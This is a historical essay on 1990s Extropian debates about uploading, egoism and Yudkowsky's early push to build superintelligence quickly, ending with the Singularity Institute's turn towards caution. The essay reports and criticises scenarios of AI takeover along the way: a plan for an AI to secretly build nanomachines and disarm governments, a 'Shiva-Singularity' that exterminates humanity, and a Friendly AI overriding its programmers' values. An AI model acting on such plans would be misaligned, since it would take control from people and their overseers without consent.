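These figures also leave out the chance that humanity lasts long enough to try. Yudkowsky put the chance of his building AI before a nanotechnological war at between 30 and 40 per cent, and he did not expect uploading until about 2040. If the chance of reaching AI in time is 30 per cent and AI has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the quick route gives a selfish person a 3 per cent chance of survival. Den Otter's route gives him a 50 per cent chance if humanity lasts until people can upload, so it is better if humanity has more than a 6 per cent chance of lasting that long. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of being friendly, which was Yudkowsky's usual estimate, the quick route gives 15 per cent. Den Otter's route is then better only if humanity has more than a 30 per cent chance of lasting until 2040, but it has only a 30 per cent chance of lasting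 until AI arrives twenty years earlier. A pure egoist could side with either man, depending on how friendly he expected AI to be and how soon he expected a war.

Den Otter's view of war is the weakest part of his case. He pointed out in August that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the bomb, and that most people would probably survive one, while a malevolent AI "would kill *everyone*". That difference matters a great deal to someone who cares about humanity, but an egoist should care only about whether he himself dies, and a war that kills a third of all people gives him, on average, a one in three chance of dying. Den Otter hoped to improve those odds by leaving the planet. Another member, Billy Brown (1999), replied that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people to keep advancing. A Mars refuge would have to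 be enormous already to keep working on uploading, as den Otter wanted.

Michael Lorrey, another regular, objected that somebody has to go first, so if everyone refused to let another person become a Power before him, nobody would ever upload (Lorrey 1999). Den Otter replied that the members of the club would all transcend together. But every other member would then be a Power that wasn't den Otter, which he had called unacceptable that same morning. He later admitted that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself", and defended the plan as at least a fighting chance. By then he had given up his absolute rule and was comparing odds, as Yudkowsky did.

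Lorrey wanted to screen candidates for ascent with lie detectors and something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this useless, because even the kindest person might turn into a genocidal Power. By that reasoning, den Otter couldn't predict what he would become either. Yudkowsky asked whether, if two minds ended up in exactly the same state, it would matter that one had started as den Otter and the other as Bill Gates. Den Otter said it would, because his consciousness demanded continuity and he wanted to feel the ascent personally. He said he was already unlike the child he had been at two or five, but still thought of himself as the same person. His answer is consistent, and it means he wanted to preserve his stream of experience and was willing to lose his character.

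The two men disagreed most deeply about what the aim should be. Den Otter held that survival is the prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky replied that survival is useful for most goals but not all, since a person who wants to maximise human happiness may have good reason to die for it. He added that being useful does not make survival an end in itself. In September he complained that den Otter dismissed every human emotion as an accident of evolution but made an exception for selfishness. Den Otter answered that selfishness might be arbitrary but kept you alive, and that pleasure is better than death. If so, other people's pleasure is also better than their deaths, and he gave no reason for counting only his own.

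### What Yudkowsky was prepared to give up

On the evening of 25 March Yudkowsky wrote to Lorrey about his own death. He imagined that superintelligences might keep a "suboptimal" humanity alive only because killing people off might frighten other intelligent species away from their own Singularities. In that case, he wrote, he "would commit suicide" so that his share of the resources could go to something better, provided that his death alone did not frighten the other species too. People who quote the line without this very strange condition make him sound readier to die than he was.

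Less than half an hour earlier, he had been more careful, telling Lorrey that he could conceive of wiping out humanity, himself included, to save many other intelligent races, but that "under no conditions would I use us for spare atoms". He explained that he had deliberately set no condition that would trigger such a decision, because a fallible mind is more likely to trigger it by mistake than to use it well. He expected a superintelligent version of himself to drop the rule, since it would no longer need the protection. By August he had gone further, writing, "It's not my job to care whether or not humanity survives". He hoped that superintelligences would discover what was objectively right, and he did not assume that this included his survival or anyone else's.

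Den Otter and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the forecast. Both expected superhuman minds within decades and thought these minds might regard people as insects. In March Yudkowsky called the treatment people could expect from them a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Den Otter concluded that he must not allow such minds until he could be one, while Yudkowsky concluded that he should build one at once. They differed about the odds, as the figures above show, but Yudkowsky's willingness to die came from his ethics, not from any estimate of the odds.

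Other posts from the same day make it hard to believe that Yudkowsky's real motive was self-preservation, though the word "supplement" could suggest it. Many people on the list cared about living for ever, and he chose arguments that would appeal to them. "Altruism really is the best strategy, even from a selfish perspective," he wrote that afternoon. Den Otter, conversely, included arguments that would appeal to altruists. He recommended his club to "the egoist and altruist alike" and argued that kindly uploads would protect the people left behind. Because both men chose arguments to suit their readers, those arguments are not a safe guide to their motives.

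By then Yudkowsky was also adding up years of life across all of humanity, as a utilitarian would. When den Otter said in August that an extra decade of life was better than nothing, Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had lived about five trillion person-years so far, so ten more years for six billion people would add about 1 per cent. Then he pretended to remember that den Otter was "only doing the calculations for den Otter". Yudkowsky made his estimate three years before Bostrom's 2002 paper and used it to play down the value of delay. He left out the people who might live after a Singularity that went well.

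### Why selfish people disagreed about speed

In 1998 den Otter wrote that the only selfish reason he accepted for hurrying was that people die. He added that there would be much less of a rush if medicine could stop ageing without the help of a superintelligence. Until then, an egoist's best policy depends partly on age. If uploading arrived in 2040, somebody who was 25 in 1999 would be 66 and could reasonably wait for it. Somebody who was 60 would be 101, and would have to choose between a risky AI and almost certain death.

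Cryonics makes waiting less risky, because a person who dies before the technology arrives keeps some chance of seeing it. Den Otter had signed up for cryonics. He still thought failure and death were the most likely outcome, and reasoned that he had nothing to lose by trying. Each year of delay also gave people another year of ordinary life, which matters more the surer they are that the Singularity will be fatal.

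Concern for other people could also be a reason to want faster progress. Brown thought a disastrous Singularity very unlikely and argued that the longer it took to reach "practical immortality", the more people would die. An old egoist would also have wanted faster progress, but a young egoist who shared den Otter's fears would have opposed it.

### How common the egoists were

Few people on the list defended den Otter's position in full. His clearest ally was Bryan Moss, who called himself an "ultra egoist" and joked that for somebody like him a whim to destroy humanity might count as justifiable suicide. Moss (1999) said his philosophy had grown out of the list's discussions of egoism and utilitarianism. Yudkowsky named only den Otter and Moss as possible first uploads who worried him.

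Others held views in between. Lee Daniel Crocker called himself an altruist "specifically because it serves my needs". He could get what he wanted only by cooperating, and he admitted that his attitude would probably change if that were no longer true. He was also more committed to rationality than to humanity, and said that he wouldn't trust himself as the first upload. Lorrey replied by proposing built-in restrictions on the first uploads until there were perhaps 10,000 of them, enough to keep any one in check. In September 1998, however, Lorrey had suggested that an AI should pursue its own long-term rational self-interest. He thought that if libertarian theory was correct, such an AI would interfere with others as little as possible. Yudkowsky (1998) objected in *Re: AI Prime Directive* that programmers should not force any goal on it.

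More's views on policy were fairly close to den Otter's. He favoured enhancing humans before building independent superintelligences, and agreed that people should face potentially hostile superintelligences from a position of strength. But he did not want total control, even for himself, because he believed that very powerful beings would still gain from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter replied that cooperation is for the weak, and that a mind able to copy and redesign itself would have no use for peers and would see them as rivals for resources.

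A simple wish to survive was more common. In June 1999 Brian Atkins, who helped found the Singularity Institute a year later, thought it might be nice to be in space, or to have an uploaded copy of himself there, before one of the futures under discussion arrived. That August Clint O'Dell asked what people meant by "surviving singularity", a phrase he had heard a lot.

These counts come from a handful of frequent posters in a few threads from 1998 and 1999, on a list with hundreds of readers. People with extreme views probably wrote more than their share, and nobody took a poll. Some members doubted the whole discussion. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg thought such scenarios ignored economics and how people act together. Lyle Burkhead (1999) quoted him with approval and compared the debaters to Scientologists. Yudkowsky agreed that the Mars colony was a fantasy, but answered that no "mysterious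 protective field" kept humanity safe from its own mistakes.

The Extropians' reputation troubled other transhumanists. Gleiberman describes how Bostrom and others distanced themselves from Extropian politics in the late 1990s and founded new organisations, including the World Transhumanist Association. Yudkowsky's account of his own motives also changed. In August 1999 he told den Otter that he cared about neither his own survival nor humanity's. In January 2001 he wrote that one of the primary moral reasons for the Singularity was to stop 150,000 deaths a day, and that this had been constant since he first heard the word.

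## Yudkowsky's early case for building superintelligence quickly, 1996 to 2000

In January 2001, Yudkowsky claimed that he had always wanted to stop the daily deaths. Readers can check this because he had been publishing his reasons since he was a teenager. Between 1996 and 2000 he wrote essays, mailing list posts, a strategic plan and a creed, all urging people to create a smarter-than-human mind as soon as possible. He changed his premises several times but kept the conclusion.

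### The interim meaning of life

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the Extropian list about two new web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). In "Staring into the Singularity" he tried to show that people cannot comprehend minds smarter than their own, and so it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity. He also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The other page, "Algernon's Law", was a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology.

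It is hard to know exactly what the essay said in 1996. A commenter on the *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one Yudkowsky updated in 2000, after the Singularity Institute was founded. His announcement and his list posts from the next few weeks are better evidence of what he thought in 1996.

Yudkowsky called the meaning "interim" because he did not know what finally matters. He argued that a much smarter mind might find out, so creating one comes first whatever the answer. In a post of 2 December, he separated the problems people had to solve before the Singularity from those that could wait. He left for later whether the Singularity was a good thing, whether the Powers would be ethical, and whether anyone could revive the frozen dead. He thought short answers were enough for the moment, and gave "Almost certainly", "of course" and "consider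 the alternative".

At that time Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to turn the Earth into "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that consume everything to make copies of themselves. He did not want to start with AI, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex. He wanted to enhance a few people first, which he thought might take two years, and let them handle the rest. He settled on AI as the way to beat nanotechnology only later.

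### Why he expected a superintelligence to be moral

The next day Yudkowsky argued that the Powers would "of course" be ethical. Someone who crosses a room to get a tissue wants to blow their nose, and should change plans if they notice a tissue within reach. A mind therefore does better if it can ask what justifies each of its goals. If it keeps asking, it reaches goals that evolution or upbringing put there, and these have no justification. A mind that questioned everything would look for a goal that justifies itself, which he compared to the First Cause, the cause that needs no earlier cause. Such a goal would not depend on any particular mind, so it would hold for all of them. A Power that had not yet found it would adopt the same interim goal as Yudkowsky and keep looking.

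One list member objected that "self-justifying" means nothing, because justification is a relation between two different things. Two days later Yudkowsky replied that reference is also a relation between two things, yet some sentences refer to themselves. His reply defends the concept but does not show that any goal is self-justifying.

The deeper problem with the tissue example is that it only shows someone testing a lower goal against a higher one. You question the trip across the room because you still want to blow your nose. A mind questioning its highest goal has no higher goal to test it against, and no reason to give it up unless it already wants its goals to be justified. Yudkowsky wanted his goals to be justified, and he assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would too.

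He did see that knowing the right goal might not be enough. He wrote that the Power would be ethical only if the meaning it discovered could override its built-in goals, so he opposed giving machines anything like Asimov's laws, which might prevent them from acting on what they learned. He also accepted that human lives might have no objective meaning, in which case he did not, "ethically speaking", care whether "we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that they did have meaning, partly on faith and partly for reasons he had not published.

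### Ethical, but perhaps lethal

By September 1998 Yudkowsky was less confident that a moral superintelligence would spare anyone. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, the post that prompted den Otter's first questions, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had grown up wanting to upload himself, build his own planet and explore the galaxy with "effective immortality". Then he read a paragraph on page 47 of Vinge's *True Names* and decided on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. At first he was sure that the Powers would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. He came to distrust this belief because it suited him so well. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought that efficiency alone might require them to take people apart. He accepted that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and everyone else.

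Yudkowsky wrote that "a good philosophy is one that contradicts you." This helps guard against wishful thinking, but a false theory can be as unwelcome as a true one. He also wrote that his dedication to the Singularity barely changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

Yudkowsky (1998) gave part of the reason in *Singularity Analysis*. He thought there was a moderate chance that life is meaningless, but said that this chance cancels out when one decides where to put one's effort. If every goal has zero value, no action is better than any other, so one can ignore the possibility unless it is certain. This reasoning works for a meaningless universe but not for one in which people matter and a superintelligence kills them anyway, because some actions in that universe are much better than others. Yudkowsky could set that case aside only by assuming that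 a superintelligence would not make such a mistake.

In a puzzle from January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) supposed in *Singularity Mind-Benders* that mortal life is meaningless and that a superintelligence would logically use people for their atoms. People who knew this would refuse to build one. The superintelligence would gain by promising them a quadrillionth of its computing power if they built it, but they couldn't bargain with it until it existed, and by then they would have no leverage. He asked how they could make it keep the promise. In *Singularity Analysis* he had given a low probability to a similar pact, in which superintelligences everywhere set aside a tiny share of their resources for the species that created them.

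### How fast a machine could improve itself

Yudkowsky wrote *Singularity Analysis* mainly to answer Max More, who accepted that people would build a human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky went further than Good's 1965 argument by trying to say when the gains from self-improvement would shrink.

Yudkowsky argued that a program's intelligence depends on its power, meaning the computing hardware available, and its efficiency, meaning how well it uses that hardware. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent on the same hardware. If each round of improvement yields much less than the last, the program stalls. If each round yields at least as much, it keeps improving until it can design better hardware, which increases its power too. He expected a machine to stall below human level, while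 it could tune its code but not redesign it, and then to quickly surpass human level once it understood its own design.

Yudkowsky also offered a strong argument for More's side, that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a natural limit for any mind. He answered that a much simpler biological process, not human intelligence, wires human brains, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a machine that rewrites itself. If a machine did get stuck at human level, he thought it could stay there for ten years at most. He called his view of where the last obstacle lay "just a guess" and admitted that More could be right.

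### The nanotechnology deadline

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the goal of moving "as fast as possible" into a schedule. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first. He gave 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, as he had on the Extropian list. His central estimate for nanotechnology had been 2012, with a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, but he moved it to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments.

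The date for AI roughly matches the hardware figures in the 2000 update of Yudkowsky's (1999) *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. IBM was aiming to build a computer by 2005 with about a hundredth of the human brain's computing power. With computing power doubling every two years, closing the gap would take about thirteen more years, until 2018.

So nanotechnology would come first, and Yudkowsky believed it would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war". He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop its military uses, keep others from getting it, and then use it for blackmail or attack. Others would try to steal it or seize power. He thought most people would probably die, and that there was a significant chance everyone would. In his view, nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made war unlikely, and nanoweapons lacked them. But he admitted that he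 found it difficult to picture "the specific descent into chaos", or even his own reaction to nanotechnology, which weakens his claim that war was inevitable.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave several reasons not to ban nanotechnology. If democracies banned it, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. If technology enthusiasts tried to suppress one another's technologies, they would all spend their time on sabotage. A law against nanotechnology would also make it easier to pass one against AI. He did not trust himself to know better than the people developing nanotechnology, and he thought their research might turn out to be necessary for AI.

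Since he could not slow nanotechnology, he wanted to speed up something that could overtake it. He thought uploading was too far off, but that AI was mainly a matter of software, which investors could accelerate fairly easily. He therefore set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI, though he preferred 2005.

Even if nanotechnology would lead to war, the case for racing depends on what delay would achieve. Suppose that a superintelligence was a coin flip for humanity, as Yudkowsky had said in March 1999, and that building one first would prevent the war. Racing then gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival. Yudkowsky thought that somebody would build a superintelligence eventually, so humanity's chance if it waits is the same 50 per cent multiplied by its chance of surviving nanotechnology, and waiting can never be better. But if the extra time let people make a superintelligence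 safer, and raised the 50 per cent to 80, waiting would be better as long as humanity had more than a 62.5 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky denied that delay would help in this way, writing that it "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". This was easier for him to believe because he was confident that a superintelligence would work out for itself how to behave morally, in which case more time before its arrival would not make it safer.

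### What the plan involved

He proposed to begin with a new programming language, followed by open-source AI tools that would help programmers find errors. He hoped an industry would grow around the tools and pay for much of the research. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would support the work and finally build the self-improving machine, which he named Elisson.

Once Elisson could reach superintelligence, the staff would quietly rent a supercomputer for it and give it a small nanotechnology laboratory. Yudkowsky guessed that it would have molecular machines working within days. They would multiply in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. Disarming every government without asking would take control from people, whatever the machine did next, but he presented this as the happy ending. "The pain ends," he wrote, and 150,000 deaths a day would stop.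 In August 1999 he had told the Extropian list that it would all be "over before anyone has time to panic", and added, "Or at least that's the idea."

He also planned for nanotechnology arriving before superintelligence. The priority would then be to get some people to safety, probably on a space station, before armies had nanotechnological weapons. This resembles den Otter's refuge on Mars, but den Otter wanted to be in the refuge himself. Yudkowsky wrote that the survival of individuals, "including ourselves", must come second to that of the species, because any surviving intelligence would sooner or later produce a Singularity. In case of nuclear war, he suggested storing the basic knowledge of AI where survivors, perhaps in Australia, could find it.

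He defined failure in the same spirit, as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevents the Singularity. Billions of deaths, he wrote, "would probably count as at least a partial failure". He thought most of his readers wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, but his definition makes the Singularity the goal and the number of survivors secondary.

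### The motives in the Principles

Yudkowsky dated *The Singularitarian Principles* 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001. Some sentences must be later additions, because they mention his work on Friendly AI, his name for a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for people. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works towards it. He wanted to unite people with different reasons for doing so, and discussed several of those reasons.

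Yudkowsky's "survivalist reason" concerned the survival of humanity rather than personal survival. He argued that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that people could choose only which came first, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

He then argued that delay would condemn many people then living to death from old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way until "Apotheosis", his word for a future of endless life and growth for every human being. Singling out his own grandparents made the appeal partial, though not selfish, since he did not mention himself.

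At 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or roughly 9 per cent of the six billion people then alive. Someone who counted only those six billion should still accept the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than nine percentage points. So the daily deaths alone don't show that haste is right whatever the risk. Yudkowsky's argument also depended on his claim that delay would make nobody safer.

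Yudkowsky put the "transhumanist and altruist reasons" together under the heading of Apotheosis. A transhumanist could look forward to becoming something like a god, and an altruist to everyone becoming one. He hoped that even the most selfish transhumanists would think making everyone a god sounded at least as much fun as being one. He explained that he went to "such lengths not to say anything bad about selfishness" because a number of transhumanist ethical philosophies are selfish "in a foundational sense", which he thought was part of an overreaction to Communism. A Singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood", but had to believe that godhood was available to everyone else too. He did not count as Singularitarians those who expected the first upload to win everything and wanted to be that upload.

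The Principles are a poor guide to how selfish the movement was, because Yudkowsky wrote them to keep egoists and altruists working together. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had advised writers on how to win over people who feared technology. He told them to give moral and idealistic reasons and not to offer a "big carrot" such as eternal life, which these readers had learned to think of as unnatural. He also wanted writers to appeal only to emotions they themselves drew on, so the advice doesn't prove insincerity. But anyone who followed it would have sounded more altruistic in public than on the Extropian list.

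Yudkowsky said he was working to end all the world's problems, including child abuse, poverty, old age and death. "That's how I got into this in the first place," he wrote. His September 1998 post suggests a different motive. In it he recalled childhood dreams of immortality and then Vinge's paragraph, but didn't mention the daily deaths. This earlier account is less flattering, and so more credible. He also said that because he was trying to help save the world, he lived without the guilt of being comfortable in a rich country, which was "a nice feeling". In June 1999 he had complained about a society that teaches people they will fail at self-sacrifice. He seems to have wanted to live heroically at least as much as he wanted to live a long time.

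### The Shiva-Singularity

In the same document, Yudkowsky asked what people should do if they somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including Singularitarians. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". He considered dying "in the creation of something better" much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

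His comparison of one kind of death with another understates the loss. A twenty-year-old killed when the superintelligence arrives loses perhaps sixty years they would have lived before dying of old age, and nobody alive benefits, since by hypothesis the machine kills everyone. On a person-affecting view, the Shiva-Singularity is therefore a disaster, unless a war was about to kill the same people anyway. An egoist would reject it for the same reason. Someone who cares about humanity's survival would also reject it, unless they saw the machine as humanity's heir, as Moravec saw his "mind children".

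The passage makes sense only if the value of the new mind can outweigh the loss of every human being. That is a very impersonal consequentialist judgement, but not obviously a utilitarian one, because Yudkowsky did not say that minds of the new kind would be happier or more numerous than people. Good had measured his zombie world by its welfare, whereas Yudkowsky left "better" undefined. Elsewhere in the Principles he called intelligence "the essence of morality", and said that people may be too young as a species to understand the ultimate grounds for choosing. If superintelligences did take humanity apart, he wrote, perhaps they would be right, and people clever enough to understand the reasons would agree.

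This argument can excuse anything a superintelligence does, because one can always dismiss human objections by saying that a wiser person would approve. It also conflicts with Yudkowsky's statement in March 1999 that he would under no conditions use people for spare atoms, because building a machine that one knows will do so is not very different from doing it oneself.

Yudkowsky called this outcome much less attractive than Apotheosis, but he raised it because he thought people who had openly faced the worst possibility would be less afraid of it and would forecast better. That September, in *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) had written that his first priority was "to serve the ultimate good", which he hoped would turn out to be Apotheosis. In the Principles he refused to hope for any Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good.

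### Which kind of reason it was

Self-interest explains little of Yudkowsky's position. His childhood hopes were selfish, but by 1998 he was prepared to die for the project, and about a year later he ranked the survival of the species above his own. Most of his urgency depended on his forecast that nanotechnology would arrive before AI and lead to war, but that forecast gave him no basis for choosing a goal.

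Yudkowsky's method was consequentialist, and in an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity* he explained how to choose between actions by their expected value. For example, one action might carry a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a Singularity, while another carries a 20 per cent chance of war and a 45 per cent chance of a Singularity. If all other outcomes count as zero, the first action is better only if a Singularity is more than twice as good as a war is bad. He said he never did the arithmetic, because rough comparisons were enough. He also saw that the absolute probabilities matter less than how far an action shifts them.

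The formula depends on values, and in 1996 Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew the right ones. He still thought so in 2000, when he said his "ultimate reason" for being a Singularitarian was that there was at least one more moral argument, as deep as any he knew, still to discover. Altruism mattered to him too, and he used the number of people who die each day to quantify what was at stake. But the reason he stated first and kept longest was that a greater mind should find out what is good and then bring it about.

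Yudkowsky was already reasoning as a consequentialist before 2002, but he concluded that he should build a superintelligence quickly. The catastrophe he wanted to prevent then was a war fought with nanotechnology. He knew that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and treated this as a risk worth taking or even as a verdict that people ought to accept. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, written after he had changed his mind, he recalled that he had known nanotechnology could wipe out humanity and had still believed that the Singularity was "invulnerable". According to Torres, he now puts the probability that AI will annihilate humanity above 95 per cent.

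## The Singularity Institute's move from speed to safety, 2000 to 2005

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence before anyone could start a nanotechnological war. By May 2004 the Institute had a policy of not starting the project until somebody had proved that it would benefit humanity. The shift from haste to caution was only partial, because the founders had wanted a friendly machine from the beginning and the Institute was still talking about speeding up AI in 2004. The biggest change was in how hard Yudkowsky thought it would be to make a machine friendly.

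### The founding mission

The Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the US tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it kept this wording until 2006. In September 2000, Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete, partly because the Institute now existed and partly because his AI strategy had changed fundamentally.

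In his critical review *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, considered fear of nanotechnology a substantial part of the case for founding the Institute. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a 1999 message from Yudkowsky that supports this view. Yudkowsky said that, as an altruist, he did not care whether the Singularity came "now or in ten thousand years", but he was in a rush because he thought humanity would soon be dead without it.

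That remark is hard to reconcile with his later claim that he had always wanted to stop the daily deaths. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 billion people would die during a delay of ten thousand years. Either he exaggerated in 1999, or the daily deaths became important to him later. The remark also means that he was hurrying only to escape another danger, so he would have reason to slow down if he learned that hurrying was more dangerous.

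Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had suggested that an AI set to work on the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out. In 2000 Yudkowsky regarded this as a beginner's worry. On 24 October he told the Extropian list that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far" and was still at the stage of "subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal", meaning a machine that undermines its main purpose, such as helping people, while pursuing one of the steps towards it.

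### What "Friendly" meant in 2001

Eight months later he published a nearly book-length treatment, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in systems able to make real plans in pursuit of goals. Ben Goertzel, then chief technologist of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky thought that such systems might improve far past the human level very quickly. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine being stupid or believing something false, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Vinge had reached the same view about confining such machines in 1993, but Yudkowsky concluded from it that people have to build a machine that has good goals.

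This broke with his 1996 view that intelligence would lead a mind to the right goals. Intelligence helps a mind find actions that achieve a goal, but the goal itself depends on how the mind came to be. Humans easily mistake the many traits they share through evolution for traits that every mind must have.

Yudkowsky traced the stories people tell about AI to human social instincts, and so to evolution. Some writers imagine machines as enemies and worry about revolution, while others imagine them as allies who may betray us or comrades whose affection may fail. In a chapter on anthropomorphism, he argued that selfishness is an evolved trait. Animals that looked after themselves left more descendants, but a programmed mind has no such ancestors. It has a reason to protect itself only if staying in existence serves some goal it already has.

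If machines do not inherit resentment or ambition, people have less reason to expect a rebellion, and Yudkowsky called the idea of an AI rebelling like a human political faction absurd. By the same argument, machines do not inherit pity either, but in 2001 he stressed the reassuring implication.

Yudkowsky's treatment of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is an example of this. A sceptic might say that an AI asked to solve it would turn the solar system into computing hardware and exterminate humanity along the way. Yudkowsky replied that the story is alarming only because everybody who hears it, including the sceptic, knows that this would be unfriendly. People make such judgements using complicated mental machinery. If somebody could build an AI that fully understood this machinery, he thought, there might be no need to compromise. But a machine could understand exactly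 why people would object to being turned into hardware and still do it, because knowing what people want is different from wanting it too.

Yudkowsky did not propose to solve this with a list of rules, since nobody could list the right action for every situation. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller should therefore find out which side is safer and direct cars there, whatever its programmers believed. The example is convenient because the whole dispute is about a fact. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of any interesting real issue that people had argued entirely as a question of fact.

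He wanted the machine to correct its makers about values as well. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and it would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better philosophy. In a shorthand meant for human readers, he summed up the aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He still wanted the technology to go ahead. On policy, he marked regulation and Joy's relinquishment with a minus sign, and selective support for good projects with a plus.

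### Lives per dollar

By then Yudkowsky was also comparing his cause with ordinary charities. In October 2000 a member of the Extropian list doubted his claim that dollars given to the Extropy Institute accomplished "around a hundred times as much". Yudkowsky replied with a calculation, which survives in a reply by Brian Atkins. He supposed that the Extropy Institute would spend $1 million in total before the Singularity and deserve 0.01 per cent of the credit for a successful outcome. With six billion lives at stake, its share would be 600,000 lives, or six lives for every ten dollars. If its work instead brought the Singularity four days sooner, it would save the same number, at 150,000 deaths a day. He thought the Red Cross would struggle to save another six lives with another thousand dollars.

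The hundredth of 1 per cent was a guess, but the argument barely depends on it. Even if the Red Cross could save six lives for $1,000, the Extropy Institute would match it with credit for one millionth of a successful outcome. This makes the argument hard to refute but also hard to trust, because nobody can tell a contribution of one in a million from no contribution, or from a harmful one. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, said it was not at all clear that reaching the Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them. Brian Atkins replied that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity, and that discussions like theirs made a friendly one more likely. Yudkowsky's calculation assumed that "we win", so it made no allowance for losing.

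The Institute took the same line in public two years later. On 1 October 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced new web pages, including "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and "Why Small Donations Matter". Gleiberman quotes both. In the first, the Institute recommended smarter-than-human AI as a way to directly solve "such contemporary problems as cancer, AIDS, world hunger, poverty". In the second, it asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" and called the Singularity the most effective known way to invest a given sum and bring "the largest possible amount of real good to the greatest number of people". The wording is close to the utilitarian slogan about the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

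Effective altruists later built a movement on this kind of comparison, in which a donor asks how much good a dollar does in unrelated causes and gives where it does the most. The Institute was asking its donors to do this five years before GiveWell existed and seven years before Giving What We Can. The "EffectiveAltruism" page on the SL4 wiki appeared three months after the new website. So this circle did not get its consequentialist reasoning about charity from effective altruism.

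The 2002 appeals promised benefits such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty, while later effective altruist arguments for AI safety promised to prevent a catastrophe. The October 2000 calculation counted the six billion people then living and left out future generations. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which made the case from future lives, came out in 2003. The Institute also lacked the kind of evidence that GiveWell would later demand of charities. It asserted that its work was the best use of a dollar, but donors could not check the probability or size of the benefit.

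Gleiberman sees such appeals as part of an effort to make transhumanism respectable. She cites a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, that advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety and fairness. The Institute may well have wanted to look respectable, and fundraising pages are poor evidence of private motives. But the altruistic calculation was not invented for outsiders. Yudkowsky had made the Red Cross comparison two years earlier to Extropians, a readership that included avowed egoists and did not need appeals to the greatest good for the greatest number.

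### Late 2002

Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. His fullest account of it is *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of a series of 2008 posts about his early errors. He says he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done if anybody had carried them out. He had recently come to think of an AI as a process that steers the world towards some outcome, and he now saw that few of the possible outcomes were good for people. He concluded that he had spent six years not changing his mind, and that he had to stop.

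Stopping was difficult, he recalls, mostly because he would have to say "I'm not ready to write code." In his field, people earned respect by having a program, or at least being ready to write one as soon as the funding arrived. There was no recognised position for somebody who intended to build a general AI but was still trying to work out how. He had absorbed this attitude himself.

He also gives a deeper reason, which is that he had not felt, "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". He says that he had always worn his seat belt and knew that he could die, but had thought the future was indestructible. His upbringing had taught him to treasure that future as something "far more important than my own life", so the remark does not support the theory that fear of AI began with the wish to survive. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not emotionally believe that it could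 fail.

He also rejected an argument he had once used. People building AI would tell him that if they slowed down to work on safety, a careless rival would finish first. He decided that this treated the problem as an exam graded on a curve, when even the best team in the world could kill everyone. He compared a project that does not understand the dangers to a person stepping onto ground that may contain a landmine. However clever the arguments for taking the step, he now thought he should have refused to move until he knew the ground was safe.

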